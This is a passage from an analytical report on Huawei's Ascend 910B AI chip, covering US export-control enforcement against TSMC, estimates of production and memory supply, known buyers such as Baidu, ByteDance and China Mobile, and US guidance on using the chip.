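Sources told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion. The rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a penalty of that size implies orders worth at least $500 million. For comparison, the disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over sales to Huawei worth more than $1.1 billion. The Commerce Department normally begins such a case with a proposed charging letter, which gives the company 30 days to respond.

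No charge or fine against TSMC appears to have become public by early December 2026. The House Select Committee on China praised the department in December 2025 for holding TSMC accountable, but cited only the April report of a possible fine. In a joint statement on chip smuggling, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said export-control penalties had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but they did not mention TSMC.

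In January 2025 BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in response to the Sophgo affair. As Alper explains, it requires chipmakers to scrutinise orders from companies that could be fronts. A foundry must presume that an advanced chip needs an export licence unless it completes specified checks or the chip's designer is on an approved list. CSIS thought the rule would probably close the shell-company route, though it warned that an approved designer might be tempted to buy on Huawei's behalf.

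The rule set out what foundries should presume about a chip, but the licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had issued the same week. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which left it unclear whether a foundry needed a licence to supply an unvetted company in a third country such as Singapore.

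Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still exploiting poor screening that September to get network-switch chips and a server processor from TSMC through shell companies.

Politicians from both parties pressed BIS to act in 2026. In June, Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim asked it to deal with subsidiaries of Chinese firms that order custom chips, the Miami Herald reported. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the administration had inadvertently made the Foundry Rule ineffective. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would still be illegal, but Warren complained that he would not confirm that BIS was enforcing the licence requirement meant to prevent it.

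Moolenaar took a milder view in the letter made public that August. He supported dropping the Diffusion Rule and wrote that many chip companies seemed to assume the licence requirement still applied. But he worried that others could exploit the ambiguity, and asked BIS to issue guidance or formally replace the Diffusion Rule.

A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule and gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is not approved. It also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

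Morales (2026) explains in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* that foundries can no longer rely on a customer's own specifications to judge a design's performance. TSMC responded within days. It will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and finer unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to sources in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Most Chinese designers will have to use 28- or 40-nanometre processes instead.

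### Did the controls work?

CSET concluded that export controls had "almost certainly slowed Huawei's progress". The two-year redesign brought only a modest gain, while Nvidia and AMD each tripled performance between generations. CSET reached this view before the TechInsights teardown, when it believed SMIC was making all the 910Bs. The discovery of TSMC's dies strengthens CSET's case that Huawei struggled to manufacture at home, but it shows that the ban on foreign manufacturing had failed on a large scale.

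CSIS agrees that the controls slowed Huawei and bought the United States time, but it thinks weak enforcement wasted much of their effect. In its view, the worst policy is to regulate aggressively while leaving large loopholes, because the country then takes on nearly all the drawbacks of the controls without the strategic benefits. It thinks this fairly describes the first Trump administration's approach and much of the Biden administration's. Part of the problem is that BIS has fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police all American exports with both civilian and military uses.

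## How many were made, and who bought them?

Huawei probably made between 400,000 and 660,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 and 2025, plus an unknown number in 2023. During 2025 it moved most of its production to the 910C. The known buyers are Chinese internet companies and state-owned telecoms operators, and Huawei also uses the chip in its own cloud. Most of the evidence on buyers concerns orders, and Huawei was slow to fill at least one of the largest.

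### The estimates

The lowest figures come from the Financial Times, which relied on anonymous sources. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the newspaper reported that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs and no 910Cs in 2024, and planned to make 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs in 2025. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* puts Huawei's share of China's AI chip production at more than 75%.

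In September 2025 Patel and colleagues published much higher figures. They counted 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and expected 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. The remaining 152,000 were presumably 910Bs. They present these numbers as SemiAnalysis's own data and don't show how they were derived. The totals include chips with dies from either manufacturer.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends in 2025. To work out how much memory Huawei had left, it also assumed that Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs across late 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's close agreement with Patel and colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's data in its own modelling. *Chinese tech giants secured NVIDIA H20 shipments worth billions* (TechNode, 2025) also cites a figure from Nikkei Asia, but it is for Huawei's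 production capacity rather than its actual output.

| Source | Period | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, February 2025 | 2024 | 200,000 | 0 | – | Production |
| Financial Times, February 2025 | 2025 | 300,000 | 100,000 | – | Planned production |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2024 | Most of the total | – | 507,000 | Shipments |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2025 | About 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | Expected shipments |
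| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2025 | – | – | 800,000 | Production |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Late 2024 and 2025 | About 300,000 | About 610,000 | – | Assumption in a memory model |
| Nikkei Asia, April 2025 | Not specified | – | At least 750,000 | – | Production capability |

The sources disagree less about the 910B than about the 910C. If Huawei met the plan reported in the Financial Times, it made 500,000 910Bs over the two years. It shipped at most about 660,000 by Patel and colleagues' figures. But their 2025 figure for the 910C is more than six times the newspaper's.

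The gap for 2024 is harder to explain. The Financial Times was reporting on SMIC's yield, so its sources may have counted only chips with SMIC dies, but this is unconfirmed.

Patel and colleagues dismiss "the reported number of 200k Ascend chips" as far too low, arguing that SMIC could soon make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. They do not name the source of the 200k figure. They may mean a forecast for 2025 rather than the newspaper's count for 2024, since their argument concerns SMIC's capacity from 2025 onwards.

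The arithmetic supports these figures. If SMIC's capacity is 45,000 wafers a month, 9% of it is about 49,000 wafers a year. At 80 dies per wafer, that is 3.9 million dies, of which a million would work at a yield of 26%. SMIC had less capacity in 2024, but by then Huawei was also receiving dies from TSMC.

### Could TSMC's dies have covered the shipments?

Since each 910C contains two dies, the chips shipped in 2024 and 2025 contained about 2 million dies on Patel and colleagues' figures:

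- **2024:** 507,000 dies, if every chip was a 910B
- **910Bs in 2025:** 152,000 dies
- **910Cs in 2025:** 653,000 × 2 = 1,306,000 dies

If 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, as CSIS reported, Huawei would have had to start about 871,000 to ship 653,000, for a total of 2.4 million dies.

The 2.9 million dies that Huawei reportedly obtained from TSMC would be enough for either total without any from SMIC. Huawei did use some SMIC dies, but the shipment figures alone cannot show that SMIC made most 910Bs.

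Patel and colleagues' forecast of SMIC's output seems to suggest the opposite. They expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. But elsewhere in the same analysis, they write that Huawei could have produced only 1.175 million Ascends that year, even with unlimited memory and the dies from TSMC. Both forecasts are well above the 805,000 Ascends they expected Huawei to ship.

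The higher forecast of 2.5 million SMIC dies looks optimistic. At 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed 13,000 wafers a month, most of its 7-nanometre output in early 2025. At twice that yield, it would have needed 6,500. If SMIC did make that many dies, Huawei would have ended the year with about 3 million unused. Yet Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out by mid-2026. That date makes more sense if Huawei mainly used TSMC's dies, which would have left about half a million of them at the end of 2025.

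It is unknown how many SMIC dies Huawei has packaged, how many it has in storage, and whether the TSMC total includes defective dies. Teardowns cannot settle the proportions of SMIC and TSMC dies either. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) describes the 910Cs that TechInsights took apart, but these are too few to represent hundreds of thousands of chips.

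### Why memory limited output

A 910B with 64 GB of memory needs four 16 GB stacks of HBM, according to CSET. The 910B4, with 32 GB, needs two. The 910C has two dies and 128 GB, and needs eight. Huawei therefore uses four stacks per die whether it makes 64 GB 910Bs or 910Cs.

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. The US Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between those dates.

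CSIS notes that the plan had also leaked to Bloomberg in August, which gave Huawei months to buy HBM legally, and calls the delay "an egregious failure with strategic consequences". Its industry sources said Huawei had stored enough HBM for at least a year of planned production.

TSMC's 2.9 million dies would need 11.6 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of China's 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, which is enough for 2.6 million dies before packaging losses. If these estimates are right, TSMC's dies alone would have used up all of Huawei's HBM, and extra dies from SMIC could not become finished chips unless Huawei found more.

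The 910Bs and 910Cs that Epoch AI assumes Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 contain about 6.1 million HBM stacks. If 20% of packages failed and their memory was lost, Huawei would have used 7.6 million stacks. That would leave 2.8 million in stock, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. The same calculation with Patel and colleagues' shipment figures, which include all of 2024, gives 9.8 million stacks used and very little left. This helps explain why they expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025.

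Some HBM still reached China after the ban. Patel and colleagues reported that intermediaries sent it attached to non-functional chips, although they believed this route had closed. Epoch AI estimates that enough HBM was smuggled in 2025 to make about 150,000 910Cs, but calls the estimate highly speculative.

CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM (the ordinary memory from which HBM is built), could not yet make up the HBM shortfall. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million with enough HBM.

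### Baidu, ByteDance and other technology companies

Baidu's order is the best documented. In August 2023 the search company ordered 1,600 910Bs for 200 servers for about 450 million yuan ($62 million), according to a Reuters report summarised in Silicon UK's *Baidu ‘Turns To Huawei’ For AI Chips*. Huawei had delivered about 1,000 by October and was due to send the rest by the end of the year. The price works out at about 281,000 yuan ($39,000) per chip, but the chips themselves cost less if the total included complete servers.

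A source told Reuters that Baidu was preparing for a time when it could no longer buy from Nvidia. The Decoder's *Huawei steps in as Baidu's AI chip supplier amid Nvidia restrictions* adds that the order was small compared with Chinese purchases from Nvidia, and that Baidu had trained its language models mainly on A100s. It is unknown whether Baidu used the 910Bs for training or for inference (running finished models). Baidu later focused on its own chip, the Kunlun. By April 2025 it was running a cluster of 30,000 of them, according to The Standard's *Baidu chip design unit Kunlunxin wins over 1 billion yuan orders*.

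ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ordered far more. According to Reuters' sources, cited in The Decoder's *ByteDance reportedly trains new AI model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia* (2024), it ordered over 100,000 910Bs in 2024 but had received fewer than 30,000 by July. Its order was half the Financial Times' figure for that year's production.

ByteDance was using the chips for less demanding inference, according to Capital Brief's *ByteDance taps Huawei chips for AI models amid US curbs*. The same sources said it also planned to train a new model on them, less powerful than its Doubao model, but could not set a timetable because of the shortage. A ByteDance spokesperson told Quartz, "The entire premise here is wrong."

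ByteDance then bought almost no Ascends in 2025, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's Ascend AI* (2025). Huawei either delivered the missing 70,000 chips in late 2024 or never filled much of the order. ByteDance reportedly planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan on Ascends in 2026, after losing access to Nvidia's H20, a chip built for the Chinese market.

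CSET also lists Tencent and iFlytek among the 910B's buyers, but gives no quantities. iFlytek put the chip into a product for other businesses, so some of the chips it bought may have gone to its customers. Huawei offers 910Bs through its public cloud, where customers can use them for training or inference. Huawei's own Pangu models are the clearest evidence of large-scale training on the chip.

### China Mobile's tenders

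State-owned telecoms operators buy AI servers through public tenders, which give exact quantities but often don't name the chip. In the largest, China Mobile invited bids in April 2024 for 7,994 "AI training servers for specific scenarios", the China Securities Journal (2024) reported from the tender notice. A brokerage note by Chen and Liu (2024), *中移动公布191亿AI服务器大单，高度重视AI算力投资机会*, puts the winning bids at a total of 19.1 billion yuan before tax.

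The machines were very probably Ascend servers. MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025) describes three of the seven winners, which together won about half of the order, as Huawei partners that supply Ascend servers. A fourth, Shenzhou Kuntai, advertises an AI server with Ascend processors. China Mobile agreed to pay an average of 2.39 million yuan per server, including related equipment, which is close to the 2.25 million yuan in Baidu's order for each server with eight 910Bs. If China Mobile's servers also had eight chips each, the tender covered about 64,000 chips.

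Winning a share of the tender did not guarantee sales. Moomoo's *神州数码:签署中国移动智算中心采购框架协议* reports that Kuntai's parent company announced a framework agreement for 842 servers, running to August 2025, with the final number depending on actual orders. The number China Mobile received is not public.

China Mobile had already bought on a smaller scale. Chen and Liu describe an earlier lot of 1,250 training servers, 71% of which went to two of the Huawei partners from the later tender. In April 2024 the company opened a centre in Hohhot with about 20,000 AI cards, 85% of them Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *China Mobile opens world's biggest super computing hub run by global carrier*. The centre's total of 6.7 exaFLOPS works out at 335 TFLOPS per card, which is within the 910B's range. MLex reports that the centre also uses chips from Biren, a Huawei competitor, so not all the Chinese cards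 were Ascends.

In its 2025–26 tender, China Mobile set aside a package for servers that work with Huawei's CANN software, and three Huawei partners won it. By then the servers could have contained 910Cs.

### State pressure and idle chips

Telecoms operators had political reasons to choose Huawei. At China Telecom, the domestic share of server purchases rose from about 20% in 2020 to 67.5% in the 2024–25 tender, according to Shenzhou Kuntai. These figures include both ordinary and AI servers. China Mobile has promised a network of 100,000 AI cards, using only Chinese chips, by 2028.

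The pressure spread to private companies in 2025. In August, regulators asked Chinese firms to stop placing new orders for Nvidia's AI chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by LexisNexis. The government later told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to Reuters.

Private companies still bought Nvidia chips when they could. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had ordered $12 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025, TechNode reported. In 2026 ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H200s, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*. Chinese officials were approving such orders case by case.

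Some of the Ascends bought under government pressure probably sat unused. According to CSIS, the Chinese business magazine Caijing reported that Ascends were the chips in China most likely to be underused, because buyers had responded to that pressure but few useful AI models could run on the hardware. This account is second-hand, gives no utilisation rate and covers Ascends in general, not just the 910B. CSIS also cites an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, according to which computing power sits idle because China has many small and medium-sized data centres, a problem that better Ascend software would not solve.

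### The US warning to users

In May 2025, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies everywhere that using an Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without authorisation could break US law. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, sell, use or service a controlled item if they know that an export violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur.

BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably designed these chips with US software or made them with equipment based on US technology. Huawei would then have needed a licence to send the design to a factory, and the factory would have needed another to send the chips back. Without those licences, later users could also be liable. BIS advised them to check with their suppliers that the licences existed, and warned of fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. It made an exception for people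 who obtain a chip solely to test or analyse it, as TechInsights does.

The US guidance created a presumption under an existing rule and could not physically stop anyone from using the chips, so the headline of Caixin Global's *U.S. Blocks Use of Huawei’s Most Advanced Chips* (2025) overstates its effect. In China, state-owned buyers continued to order Ascend servers. The guidance is a more serious threat to companies that depend on US technology or do business in the United States, and it may have hurt Huawei's prospects abroad. Patel and colleagues credit US controls with Malaysia's decision to distance itself from a planned Ascend project.

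### The 910B in 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, none of them 910Bs. It estimates 750,000 of the 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the 910C. The 950PR probably uses slower memory instead of HBM, which helps explain how Huawei could expand production despite the HBM shortage. Epoch's breakdown comes from a model, so Huawei may still be making small batches of the 910B.

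Buyers are also specifying newer chips. A computing platform for China Mobile's Guangdong branch will use 910Cs, according to TechNode's *China Mobile signs 155 million yuan deal for its compute platform* (2026). But each 910C contains two dies of the 910B type, so Epoch AI's figure of 430,000 910Cs would mean 860,000 dies, more than any of the estimates of Huawei's 910B shipments in 2024.
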